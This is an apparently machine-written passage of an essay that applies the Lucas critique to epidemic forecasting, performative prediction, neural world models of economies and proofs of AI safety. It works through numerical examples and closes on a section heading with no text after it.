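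The values of p and γ depend mostly on the virus, although masks can lower p. The weak point is c, which modelers usually estimate together with p from the first weeks of an outbreak, when few people have died. A standard model keeps that estimate for the whole epidemic, but c depends on what people fear and on the policy in force, which makes it a behavioral coefficient in Lucas's terms.

### The same epidemic with and without caution

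Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2026), in *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior*, let contacts fall as deaths rise. One of their formulas is

c = normal contacts / (1 + ζ × daily deaths)

where ζ measures how strongly people respond. Consider a city of one million where R₀ is 2.4, people are infectious for ten days and 1 percent of those infected die. Let ζ be 0.05, so people halve their contacts when 20 residents die in a day and resume them as deaths fall.

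The number of infectious people peaks when each case leads to exactly one more:

2.4 × S / (1 + 0.05 × daily deaths) = 1

If contacts never change, the denominator is 1, and the peak comes when S has fallen to 42 percent. With the behavioral response, the peak comes when S is still 88 percent.

| | Fixed contacts | Contacts fall with deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious at the peak | 21.9% | 2.2% |
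| Deaths per day at the peak | 219 | 22 |
| Infected by the end | 88% | 60% |
| Total deaths | 8,800 | 6,000 |

The peak is a tenth as high, but total deaths fall by less than a third. As deaths decline, people start to mix again, which keeps the epidemic going. After the peak, daily deaths in this example take almost five months to halve. Without a vaccine, the epidemic ends only when about 58 percent of the city is immune, the point at which cases decline even with normal contacts. The economist Andrew Atkeson likewise explains in NBER's *COVID’s Lessons for Future Modeling of Pandemics* that as the disease becomes rare, people stop taking burdensome precautions, and it returns.

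### Why lifting an order changes less than expected

Suppose 15 percent of the city has had the disease and a government stay-at-home order removes a quarter of the contacts people would otherwise have. The epidemic holds steady at about 11 deaths a day, and contacts are at 49 percent of normal.

When the order ends, contacts rise from 49 percent of normal only to 65 percent, because people are still afraid, and each case infects 1.33 others. An analyst who credits the order with the whole fall in contacts will expect them to double, with each case infecting 2.04 others. After the order ends, deaths climb to about 21 a day, by which point people have cut their contacts back to 49 percent on their own. When the order is imposed, contacts drop by a quarter at first, then recover as deaths fall and people relax.

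In this example, the order therefore has no lasting effect on contacts but halves the number of deaths at which the epidemic holds steady, so a small effect on behavior does not prove that an order is useless.

The opposite mistake is to assume that people's caution will outlast the policy. Senator Rand Paul argued that New York and other hard-hit places had enough immunity to drop their precautions. Ercumen, Guiteras and Spears (2021) cited the Lucas critique and replied that even if immunity had helped slow the disease there, it was enough only while people kept taking precautions. If R₀ is 2.4, cases decline once 17 percent of people are immune when contacts are at half their normal level, but 58 percent must be immune when contacts are normal.

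### Evidence from phone records

Goolsbee and Syverson (2020), in *Fear, lockdown, and diversion*, used phone location records of visits to 2.25 million businesses between March and mid-May 2020 to estimate how much of the fall in American shopping came from legal orders. Orders tended to come where the disease was spreading, and the spread also frightened people, so simply comparing places with and without orders would be misleading. Goolsbee and Syverson instead compared businesses in the same commuting zone and the same week. In the Quad Cities, for example, the Illinois towns of Moline and Rock Island were under a stay-at-home order, while Davenport, across the border in Iowa, was not.

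Visits to businesses fell by 60 percent overall, and government orders accounted for only about 7 percentage points of that. A simple regression that ignored the spread of fear gave an effect for the orders roughly ten times as large. Visits began to fall before most orders took effect, and they fell further in counties with more deaths. Customers also avoided crowds. At the low point, the busiest fifth of businesses had lost over 70 percent of their visits and the quietest fifth about 45 percent. When governments lifted their orders, visits rose by 6.8 percent, close to the 7.4 percent drop when the orders began.

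This comparison is strong evidence that assuming a fixed contact rate was wrong, but it probably doesn't measure all of the orders' effects. If the Illinois order also alarmed people in Davenport, visits would have fallen on both sides of the border and the comparison would not show that effect. Visits are also an imperfect measure of infection risk. Restrictions on restaurants and bars cut visits there by almost 30 percent and raised visits to food stores by 27 percent, and that shift may have slowed the disease even though total visits hardly changed. Syverson told Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, that there is still a sound economic case for restrictions, because people weigh their own risk of falling ill but not the full harm of infecting others.

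### Did behavioral feedback improve forecasts?

Hong, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model*, tested this retrospectively on the first year of COVID-19 in four American states. Both of their models included seasonal changes in transmission and a group of people who had caught the disease but were not yet infectious. In one model, the share of people taking precautions also grew or shrank with the level of infection. They fitted the behavioral part to 120 days of infections estimated from hospital data, then compared each model's forecasts with what happened next. The table shows the typical error in the number of infectious people per 10,000 residents:

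| State | 60 days, no feedback | 60 days, feedback | 90 days, no feedback | 90 days, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 14.8 | 9.8 | 24.4 | 12.2 |
| Arizona | 11.6 | 5.1 | 26.7 | 15.6 |
| California | 7.5 | 3.9 | 16.3 | 11.2 |
| Colorado | 2.8 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 4.3 |

In the first three states, the standard model predicted a rapid decline and missed the next wave. In Colorado, the change of season was enough to produce the next wave, so adding behavior to the model made little difference. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the behavioral model, because it had four extra parameters fitted to each state's data, while the standard model used disease parameters from the literature.

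In *Enhancing long-term forecasting*, Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan (2022) examined 490,210 forecasts of COVID-19 deaths from 61 models. For the first four or five weeks, models that simply extended patterns in the data tended to beat most models of how the disease spreads. At longer horizons the order reversed, which fits Lucas's warning that short-term accuracy is weak evidence of long-run reliability. Several of the more accurate models also allowed for changes in behavior or policy. To test these features, the researchers built a very simple model in which contacts respond to the perceived risk of death. Its forecasts, up to 20 weeks ahead, were about as accurate as those of the best models in the collection.

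Leaving out behavior also distorts estimates of the disease itself. Pant and colleagues fitted models with and without a behavioral response to deaths in 20 American locations during the first wave. The models with the response fitted better in at least 18 of them. The model without it gave a lower R₀ in every location, typically by about 1.3, because it averaged normal mixing in the early weeks with the caution that followed, but it put the share of people eventually infected about 3 percentage points higher. A government using that model could underestimate how fast the next outbreak would grow at first and overestimate how many people it would infect.

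### The case for the early warnings

The best-known early projection came from Imperial College London's *Report 9*, published on March 16, 2020. In it, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) predicted about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if nobody did anything. They described this scenario as unlikely and wrote that people would very probably change their behavior even without government orders. Economists, in a survey excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists survey epidemiological models* (2020), still objected that such figures do not match how people can be expected to behave.

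Their figures were a warning about what could happen if nobody acted. Prime Minister Boris Johnson shut down much of British social life on the day the report appeared, and BusinessLIVE's *Sobering study on Covid-19 has UK ramping up controls* (2020) linked his decision to the report. If a forecast of disaster persuades people to prevent it, the lower death toll does not show that the forecast was wrong.

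This defense justifies using the figures as a warning, but not subtracting actual deaths from 510,000 and calling the difference lives saved by lockdown, since many people would have stayed at home anyway. It also does not justify using a model that leaves out people's own caution to compare policies. *Report 9* represented each policy as a set of fixed percentage changes in contacts. In its projection for the best policy for slowing the epidemic without stopping it, patients needed about eight times as many critical care beds as Britain could provide, yet people did not change their contacts in response to the crisis.

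Riley (2020), a co-author of *Report 9*, had shown why this mattered a week earlier, in a draft for the British government's modeling advisers. Slowing the epidemic was attractive because the epidemic would end in seven months and leave the population immune. In Riley's simple model, 1.74 million people would die in that scenario, partly because most patients could not get critical care. Riley thought people would cut their contacts sharply once hospitals were full. Deaths would then fall to 446,000, but the epidemic would last at least 18 months without producing enough immunity to end it. Successful containment over the same period would keep deaths below 3,000. Allowing for caution lowered the predicted deaths and strengthened the case for strict measures. Riley hoped the results would be "a powerful positive motivation for action".

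### Estimating caution before people have shown it

Riley had no data on how people would respond to this disease and relied on experience with SARS, MERS and Ebola. Projected deaths depended heavily on when people responded and how strongly. If people waited until patients needed twice the available critical care beds, deaths rose from 446,000 to 807,000. A weaker response that began at the original point resulted in 834,000 deaths.

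Early data can't settle such questions. In the example city, when one person dies each day, contacts are about 5 percent below normal if ζ is 0.05 and 2.5 percent below if it is 0.025. The two would be hard to tell apart in noisy data, but deaths peak at 22 a day in the first case and 39 in the second.

Osi and Ghaffarzadegan (2024), in *Parameter estimation in behavioral epidemic models with endogenous societal risk-response*, used simulated epidemics with known parameters to study how well people's response to risk can be estimated. Even with the right model and accurate data on deaths, estimates from the first wave alone were biased, because people react to risk with a long delay. A model that left out this response often fitted the early data well and then failed after the peak. Small amounts of data on people's movements improved the early estimates considerably.

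Even with data from a full wave, different models of behavior can fit about equally well. *Comparative evaluation of behavioral epidemic models using COVID-19 data* (Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani, 2025) compared three behavioral models in nine places and found no single best one. In Santiago de Chile, the model that used phone mobility data put R₀ at 4.2, while the two that calculated people's response from reported deaths put it below 2. For forecasts, the mobility model also had to assume that movement would stay at its latest level, which brings back a fixed contact rate for the coming month.

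People's response can also change over time. In an update on later periods of the pandemic, the Becker Friedman Institute reported that legal orders still had only a modest effect on consumer activity. But people responded mainly to recent deaths in the summer of 2020, and more to the cumulative death toll later. A value of ζ from one period might therefore be misleading in the next.

A fitted ζ combines people's own caution with the government's policy rule, because governments also impose orders when deaths rise. Pant and colleagues acknowledge that their models cannot separate the two responses. The fitted value may forecast well while officials keep reacting as before, but they cannot use it to predict what would happen if they stopped issuing orders.

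## Machine-learned models whose use changes what they predict

When a modeler fits ζ to one wave of an epidemic, its value reflects both people's caution and the government's habits. A neural network, a flexible formula with thousands or even billions of adjustable numbers, would also combine the two if trained on the same records, and they would be even harder to separate.

### World models fitted to people's behavior

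Engineers train such networks to serve as world models. A world model predicts what follows from an agent's actions, and the agent (here a computer program) uses it to compare plans before carrying one out. In simplified form, Xu (2026), in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, writes it as

next state = F(state, action, shock)

The state is a list of numbers containing everything about the past that helps predict the future. To estimate F, engineers collect many records, each with a state, an action and the next state, and adjust the network until its predictions match the recorded next states.

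If the agent is a robot that pushes blocks, its plan doesn't affect F, because a block slides equally far whether the robot pushes it once or every morning. But people respond to an action partly based on what they expect the agent to do next.

Suppose a program sets the price of a jacket for an online shop, which pays $50 for each one. The shop's records show that it nearly always charged $100 and sold 60 jackets a week. In the few weeks when it charged $80, it sold 120, because customers expected the price to go back up and hurried to buy. A world model fitted to these records predicts a weekly profit of 60 × $50 = $3,000 at the full price and 120 × $30 = $3,600 at the discount, so the program offers the discount every week. Once customers realize this, they have no reason to hurry. If sales settle at 80 a week, the profit is 80 × $30 = $2,400, less than the shop made before it used the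 model.

The fitted F was a reduced-form relation. The figure of 120 depended on what price customers expected next week, which in turn depended on the shop's old pricing rule. Similarly, the effect of the investment tax credit in Lucas's example depended on whether firms expected it to end. More records from the same period would make the estimate more precise but no more useful for predicting the effect of a permanent discount.

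The program could include recent prices in the state, so that the model can distinguish the tenth week of a discount from the first. This helps only if the shop has tried long discounts before. The program could also vary the price at random to measure the effect, but customers who still expect the old rule will respond as they do to any surprise. As with a central bank's policy shocks, inferring the effect of a new rule from those responses requires further assumptions.

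In Xu's restatement of the Lucas critique, if the policy rule affects the next state only through the action it selects, a correctly estimated F works under every rule, and the analyst only has to feed in different actions. Xu adds that this condition holds exactly only for quantities that the past has already determined, such as the stock of machines. Prices and household spending depend on what people expect the rule to do later, so F changes with λ. Finding the new F requires solving a structural model again under the new rule.

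### Retraining on data that the model has changed

A prediction alone can cause a similar problem if people act on it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. Traffic forecasts, for example, change which roads people take.

Let m stand for the adjustable numbers in a model. (Perdomo and colleagues call them θ, which here means people's behavioral coefficients.) D(m) is the distribution of the data that arise while model m is in use, and loss(z, m) is the size of the model's error on one data point z. The model's average loss in use is

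R(m) = average of loss(z, m), with z drawn from D(m)

Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution, so m would appear only in the loss. Here the choice of m also changes the data. The theory therefore distinguishes two kinds of solution:

- An optimal point is a model with the lowest possible R(m).
- A stable point is a model that fits the data from its own use at least as well as any other model would fit those same data.

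Companies usually deal with changing data by retraining. They fit a new model to data collected while the last one was in use, deploy it, and repeat. At a stable point, retraining produces the same model.

For example, a music site forecasts the weekly downloads of a typical new song, in thousands. A high forecast attracts listeners, so downloads average

10 + 0.5 × the published forecast

If the site starts with a forecast of 10, downloads average 15. It retrains and forecasts 15, and downloads then average 17.5. The next forecasts are 17.5 and 18.75, and each round halves the remaining distance to 20. A forecast of 20 comes true, because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20.

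If the factor is 1.2 instead of 0.5, the forecasts go from 10 to 22, 36.4 and 53.7, and keep climbing until the site runs out of listeners and the formula no longer holds. The factor can also be negative. Suppose drivers avoid a road when an app predicts heavy traffic, and the number of cars per minute averages 100 − 1.2 × the forecast. If the first forecast is 40, the next three are 52, 37.6 and 54.9, and the forecasts swing more and more widely around a stable point of about 45.5.

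Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Let s be the sensitivity of the data, the most that the distribution can shift when the model changes by one unit. Let c be the least curvature of the loss, which measures how clearly the data favor one model over its neighbors, and let L be an upper limit on how fast the slope of the loss can change. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most s × L / c. Retraining therefore converges to a single stable point if

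s < c / L

For squared errors, c and L are equal, so the condition is s < 1, as in the music example. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) compares the theorem to a 1950s result by Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon, who showed that a public forecast can come true even though people react to it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any of the theorem's assumptions fails.

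A stable point may not exist. Suppose everyone goes to a club when it is forecast to be less than half full, and nobody goes otherwise. Retraining then makes the forecast alternate forever between a full club and an empty one, as in an example from Perdomo and colleagues.

Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami later weakened these conditions in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024), by showing that retraining converges for a broader class of problems if it reuses data from earlier rounds. In the traffic example, training on an equal mix of data from the last two rounds makes the swings die out. With the same method, the music site's forecasts still diverge when the factor is 1.2, but more slowly.

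*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the definition of stability to random mixtures of models. The club's forecaster could toss a coin each night to choose between forecasts of 49 and 50 percent. The club would be full on about half the nights and empty on the others, and no single forecast would fit those nights noticeably better than the coin toss. The mixture is therefore approximately stable, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to go. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) gives a method for finding stable points that allows for such sudden jumps in behavior and deploys exponentially fewer models. Fewer deployments matter because deploying a new model often costs far more than collecting data.

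The original theory by Perdomo and colleagues also assumes that D stays fixed, so the same model must produce the same distribution of data whenever it is in use. Lucas would have questioned this assumption, since people's responses can depend on more than the current model. Borrowers who learn that a bank retrains its scoring formula every month may change their behavior now to influence next month's formula. People may also need time to notice a new model, in which case the data from the first month will be misleading.

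### Why a stable prediction can be a bad one

Perdomo and colleagues describe a bank that charges risky borrowers higher interest, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose 4 percent of a group default at a low interest rate and 12 percent at a high one, and the bank charges the high rate whenever it predicts more than 8 percent. Predictions of 12 percent and 4 percent would both come true, because the first leads the bank to charge the high rate and the second the low rate. Both predictions are stable, but borrowers are much better off with the second. A bank that starts with the first will see it confirmed every year, so retraining will never reveal the second.

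The problem is worse if the bank refuses to lend to the group at all, because then it never learns who would have repaid. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) extends the theory to data like this, where decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes.

An optimal point is not necessarily better for the people concerned, since it is optimal only in having the lowest prediction error. A bank that charged rates nobody could pay would predict defaults perfectly. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two kinds of solution with a biased coin that responds to the prediction. With one choice of numbers, the chance of heads is

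0.6 + 0.2 × the predicted chance

The stable prediction is 0.75, which makes the true chance of heads 0.75 as well. But the prediction with the lowest average squared error is 0.83, which makes the true chance 0.77. Although 0.83 is too high, it makes heads more likely and the tosses easier to predict, so the average squared error falls from 0.188 to 0.183.

The gap is small because the coin responds weakly. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, for suitable losses, all stable and optimal points lie within a distance of each other proportional to s. When people respond strongly, an institution that wants the best model needs to know D(m) for models it has never used. This is the same difficulty as finding Lucas's function θ(λ) from data on one regime, and retraining does not solve it.

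### Neural networks under a new policy rule

Xu measured how badly learned models can fail under a new policy rule, using simulated economies whose workings are known. The benchmark, DSGE-Gym, consists of structural models like those central banks use. Xu simulated each economy for 5,000 quarters under one rule and trained several networks to predict the next quarter from the current one and the shocks that hit. Xu then tested the networks on 1,000 quarters from the same economy under a different rule.

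The table shows errors for a Transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. Xu scaled the errors by how much each variable moved in the original training data. In the basic economy, all the networks had errors between about 0.004 and 0.08 when the rule stayed the same. The last column shows the error after training on an equal amount of data simulated with larger shocks and several different rules.

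| Simulated economy | New rule | Trained under the old rule | Trained on many rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic economy | Higher, more persistent government spending | 2.91 | 0.30 |
| Sticky prices | Stronger response to inflation and output | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Two kinds of household | Taxes respond more to debt and spending | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Two countries | Interest rates also respond to the exchange rate | 0.18 | 0.18 |
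| Job search | More generous unemployment benefits | 4.23 | 0.15 |
| Climate damage | A carbon tax | 6.91 | 0.31 |
| New firms | Lower cost of starting a firm | 15.11 | 0.30 |

In three of the economies, the error was small from the start because the new rule kept the economy near states that were already in the training data. In the other four, the rule moved the economy to states outside that data. For instance, lowering the cost of starting a firm raised the number of firms from about 8.7 to 12.4 in the model's units. This agrees with the evidence from central banking, where a stronger response to inflation may barely change the fitted equations but a lasting change in average inflation is much harder to predict.

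The Lucas critique is only part of the reason for the large errors. In the basic economy, average government spending rises from 0.20 to 0.25, which is nearly ten standard deviations above its old average. A network could fail that far from its training data even if households responded exactly as before. A simple linear model had an error of only 0.69 in the same test, so much of the Transformer's error probably comes from its flexibility.

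The wider training data behind the improvement in the last column included the rule that Xu used for the test. The result therefore shows that a network can learn the effects of a new rule from a structural model that has already computed them, not that it can predict the effects of a rule missing from its training. Xu acknowledges this and has released a stricter test that leaves the tested rule out of the training data, but did not report results from it.

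Wider training did not always help. In a 230-variable European Central Bank model of the euro area and the United States, the Transformer's error under a new rule rose from 0.16 to 0.25. Xu suggests that the network was too small to learn so much at once. For a real economy, the quality of the simulated data also depends on the structural model that produces them. If that model treats its deep parameters as fixed when they shift with policy, the network will reproduce the mistake.

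### Networks that solve the economist's model

In *Equilibrium World Models* (2026), Schaab and Scheidegger use neural networks to find decisions for households and firms that satisfy an economic model's equilibrium conditions, which can be too hard to do by other means. The networks do not estimate how the economy moves from one state to the next, because the model already specifies that.

The usual method simulates the economy, checks the conditions in the states that come up, adjusts the network and repeats. Schaab and Scheidegger call the result self-confirming. Like the bank that predicts 12 percent, the network passes every check, but those checks use only data that its own decisions generate. A disaster that strikes once a century rarely comes up in the simulation, though it may be what the economist wants to study.

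Schaab and Scheidegger also impose the conditions in rare, stressed and hypothetical states, which they generate with the model's equations. In a simple growth model, this cut the errors during disasters to about a tenth of their previous size. In a model of several countries, their method reached a verified solution from nearly all of its random starting points, while the usual method reached none.

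They also tested a version in which people can pay for protection that makes a disaster less likely. If the network predicts the future from the current state alone, it averages over the choices people might make, and protection appears to have no value. Predicting from both the state and the choice solves the problem. A learned model used for policy must likewise take the government's action as an input, since otherwise an analyst can't use it to compare two actions.

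Schaab and Scheidegger's method meets Lucas's requirement that predicted behavior respond to policy, because the economist can change the policy rule and solve the model again. Their accuracy checks measure only how well the network solves the model's equations at the states they test. A network can solve a model perfectly even when the model is wrong about how people form expectations.

### An economy with households copied from data

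In *Economic World Model*, Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026) combined learned behavior with economic theory. They trained networks on American survey data from 2014 to 2018 to imitate how households change their spending and hours of work. Equations for firms, banks and the government turn those decisions into prices, output and debt.

The simulated spread of household spending in 2020 to 2024 overlapped with the real one by 94.9 percent. Changes in a given household were much harder to predict. The reported errors imply that the networks explained about 22 percent of the variation in changes in spending and 11 percent of the variation in changes in hours. The model's one-year forecasts of output, consumption and capital for 2024 were off by at most 0.8 percent, but it missed the collapse of 2020 until the researchers added the shock themselves.

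A language model then set taxes, with and without the simulator to test its proposals. In a scenario with an epidemic, simulated output in 2025 was 10.29 percent higher when the model could use the simulator. Most of the gain came from lower income taxes, after which the simulated households worked about 15 percent more hours.

That figure comes from the same simulator that the language model used to choose the taxes, so it shows that the search worked, not that a real economy would grow. The household networks also stay fixed when the tax policy changes. They can respond to a change in income, but they learned those responses from people who expected the tax policies of 2014 to 2018. This matters because, as in Lucas's spending example, a household that believes a tax cut is permanent will respond differently from one that expects it to end. The simulated gain also relies on hours of work,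 which the networks predicted worst.

Mi and colleagues checked the simulator against a standard life-cycle model by Mark Gertler. When the government borrowed heavily in the early years, consumption rose and total investment fell in both models. But output rose by 0.1 percent in the simulator and fell by 0.5 percent in Gertler's model, where the borrowing reduced firms' capital. Mi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison can't show which model is right, because nobody has observed the outcome.

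### Language models in place of survey respondents

Researchers can also simulate people with large language models. They describe a household and a new policy, then ask the model what the household would do. The training text includes economic theory, news and people's accounts of their own decisions, so the model may have relevant information even when no government has tried the policy. But most of that text describes behavior under past policies.

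*HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models against six American household surveys. In some tasks, the models had to estimate how households had responded to the tax rebates of 2001, the stimulus payments of 2008 or different durations of unemployment insurance. On policy questions with numerical answers, the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, had an error 13.6 percent lower than a baseline that assumed no response. Gradient-boosted trees, a standard statistical method trained separately for each task, ranked first on most of the benchmark.

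No model beat the baseline on questions about probabilities, including one about how likely people would be to move if they could take their mortgage rate with them. In the ordinary probability tasks, about 27 percent of people gave exactly the same answers as the time before, and the models predicted too much change.

Huang and colleagues found that the models did equally well on data released after their training ended, which suggests that they had not simply memorized the surveys. This check cannot cover the payments of 2001 and 2008, which economists had written about for years before the models were trained. When the researchers trained a small model on the non-policy tasks, its predictions for the policy tasks also improved.

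A realistic simulation can still be wrong about a policy's effect. Suppose households spend $4,000 a month without a government payment and $4,100 with it, while a simulation gives $4,050 and $4,060. Both figures are within about 1 percent of the truth, but the estimated effect is $10 instead of $100. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) reports simulations that pass tests of realism but get the effects of interventions wrong. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) adds that ordinary accuracy tests cannot show whether a simulation is right about a new policy's effect, because nobody can observe both what happened and what would have happened otherwise.

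Researchers can instead test the method on several related situations before trusting it in a new one. In *General Social Agents* (2025), simulated people predicted real behavior in unfamiliar strategic games only when their instructions came from theory and had already predicted it in related settings. This is some evidence that theory helps with unfamiliar situations, though a game with fixed rules is much simpler than an economy in which people must guess what the government will do next.

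Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Anticipate Behavioral Responses to Social Policies?*, adapted a language model to predict which of China's flexible workers would enroll in a pension. Much of the improvement came from adding information to the prompt, including local pension rules and a conventional regression's estimates of how workers' characteristics affect enrollment. The rules can be updated before a reform happens, but the regression estimates describe workers under the old system, so the prompt will contain wrong estimates if the reform changes how those workers decide.

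## Safety guarantees for AI systems in a world that responds to them

Some researchers hope to prove that powerful AI systems will stay within agreed limits of harm, much as engineers calculate the load a bridge can carry. Such a proof applies to a model of the world. If that model includes people, the Lucas critique is relevant again, because their behavior may change once the system is in use.

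### Proof relative to a model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed building AI systems with three additional components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The specification states mathematically which outcomes are acceptable, such as a chance of collision below one in a million trips. The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't.

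Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone is too weak. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but only under the same conditions. They note that other drivers may become more aggressive as they get used to such cars, and the estimate might then no longer hold. They also expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations. Their definition therefore requires the world model to cover all relevant future effects of the system and, where feasible, to be conservative.

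ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has funded work on safety guarantees for AI since mid-2024. The program originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through verified "gatekeepers". In May 2026 the program's new director, Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that AI had advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The program moved £18 million from training AI models to building tools for writing and checking proofs. Its first applications are in cybersecurity, and it is due to end in late 2027.

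Software is a favorable case for this method. A proof that a program never grants access without the right password can cover every possible input, so it holds however attackers change what they type. Attackers can still exploit whatever the proof's model of the system leaves out. Dalrymple and colleagues mention formally verified systems that attackers broke into through the physical properties of the hardware.

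The program also aims to cover power grids, epidemic models and models of whole economies, where people's behavior matters much more. Ammann expects that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions.

### A valid proof and a broken bound

Let λ be the parameters of the AI system's policy rule, and let θ describe how people behave around the system. H(λ, θ) is the resulting rate of harm. Before deployment, engineers measure people's behavior, θ₀, and prove that

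H(λ, θ₀) ≤ b

where b is the highest acceptable rate. Once the system is in use, people's behavior becomes θ(λ), so the actual rate of harm is H(λ, θ(λ)). The proof is still correct, but it covers only θ₀.

For example, a hospital uses an AI system to draft letters to patients, and 2 percent of the drafts contain a harmful error. Reviewers catch every error in the drafts they inspect, so

harm = error rate × (1 − share inspected)

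Harmful errors appear in 2 percent of the drafts, so when reviewers inspect 90 percent of them, errors remain in 2% × 0.10, or 0.2 percent, of the letters. The engineers prove that this rate stays below 0.5 percent. After a year of good results, the reviewers inspect only 30 percent of the drafts. The rate rises to 2% × 0.70, or 1.4 percent, nearly three times the proved limit, although nobody has changed the system. The proof held only while reviewers inspected more than 75 percent of the drafts.

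Reviewers may inspect a smaller share without becoming careless. If the system lets the hospital send twice as many letters and the number of reviewers stays the same, they can inspect only 45 percent, and harm is 1.1 percent. A better system can also lead to more harm. Suppose an earlier version made errors in 6 percent of its drafts, which kept reviewers alert enough to inspect 90 percent. Harm was then 0.6 percent, and it more than doubled after the engineers cut the error rate to 2 percent and the reviewers relaxed.

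Even a safety proof can change people's behavior. A reviewer who hears that harm is guaranteed to stay below 0.5 percent has a reason to inspect less, so a published guarantee should still hold after people have read it and responded to it.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence that people change in this way comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. The AI switched on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others, so the researchers could see how doctors performed without it after they had begun to use it regularly.

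The study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of patients in whom they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 percent lower.

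The study was observational, and the patients may have differed between the two periods. Poland suspended its screening program in January 2022, which let the centers take more patients from their waiting lists. The detection rate fell most in the two centers where it had been highest, and part of that fall could be chance variation evening out. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed. The researchers also had no record of how long doctors spent examining the bowel, so they could not check whether doctors had become less thorough. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, added that the paper does not make clear whether the later patients examined without AI were selected at random.

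A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one growth, meaning an adenoma in the Polish study and a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in the Norwegian one.

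| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The confidence interval for the experienced Norwegian doctors excludes a fall in the odds as large as the Polish estimate, but not the smallest falls in the Polish range. The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. Their later results were about the same as at the start, after adjustment for differences between patients.

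*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a study by Okumura and colleagues, called that study's results reassuring too. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study and described it as an early signal. Together, these studies leave it uncertain whether AI makes experienced doctors worse at working without it. The Polish doctors knew the AI would soon be back, while in Norway it was gone permanently. This might explain some of the difference, since people have less reason to regain a habit they won't need for long, but neither study tested this explanation.

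A changing baseline can also affect a guarantee, as it would with the Polish figures. Ammann describes specifications that limit the chance of harm relative to what would happen if the system did nothing. Detection with AI, at 25.3 percent, was higher than the doctors' unassisted rate at the time but lower than their rate before the AI arrived. Under such a specification, the same system could therefore be an improvement or a step back, depending on when engineers measured the baseline. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomized trials may have overstated the benefits of AI for this reason. Zhou replied that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial had already used AI.

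### Twice as many papers

Institutions adapt as well. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 papers in each of 2025 and 2026, and its public list for 2027 has 1,665. With the same number of reviewers, each paper would get about half as much attention.

STOC's organizers had expected growth and changed their rules before the deadline. In *Explaining the New Policies*, they wrote that AI had made it much easier to produce papers that solve important open problems without the authors understanding the problem or the field. A correct proof of a hard theorem used to be good evidence that its authors understood it, because few people could find one without that understanding. In Lucas's terms, this was a reduced-form relation between papers and understanding that depended on how people wrote papers. The committee had also relied on researchers to hold back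 weak work, and did not expect the same restraint from newcomers unfamiliar with the field's standards.

The new rules limit each author to five submissions. Authors must give their names, agree to make the paper public and record a 20- to 30-minute talk. They may use AI to write the paper and prepare the slides, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require an author to give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

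The doubling does not measure how many authors fail to understand their work, because some of the extra papers probably come from experts whose research AI has sped up, and the committee did not estimate the rest. The total also cannot show whether the rules worked, since nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without them.

Authors will probably respond to the new rules too. *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, predicted that some would hold back early results or use AI to extend them before making them public. It also described faking the whole video with AI as possible but, for now, too expensive. The talk is therefore a useful sign of understanding as long as faking one remains expensive. Reviewers may also mark down honest authors who are not native speakers of English. The committee calls the rules experiments and plans to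 revise them as it learns what works.

### Including the reaction in the model

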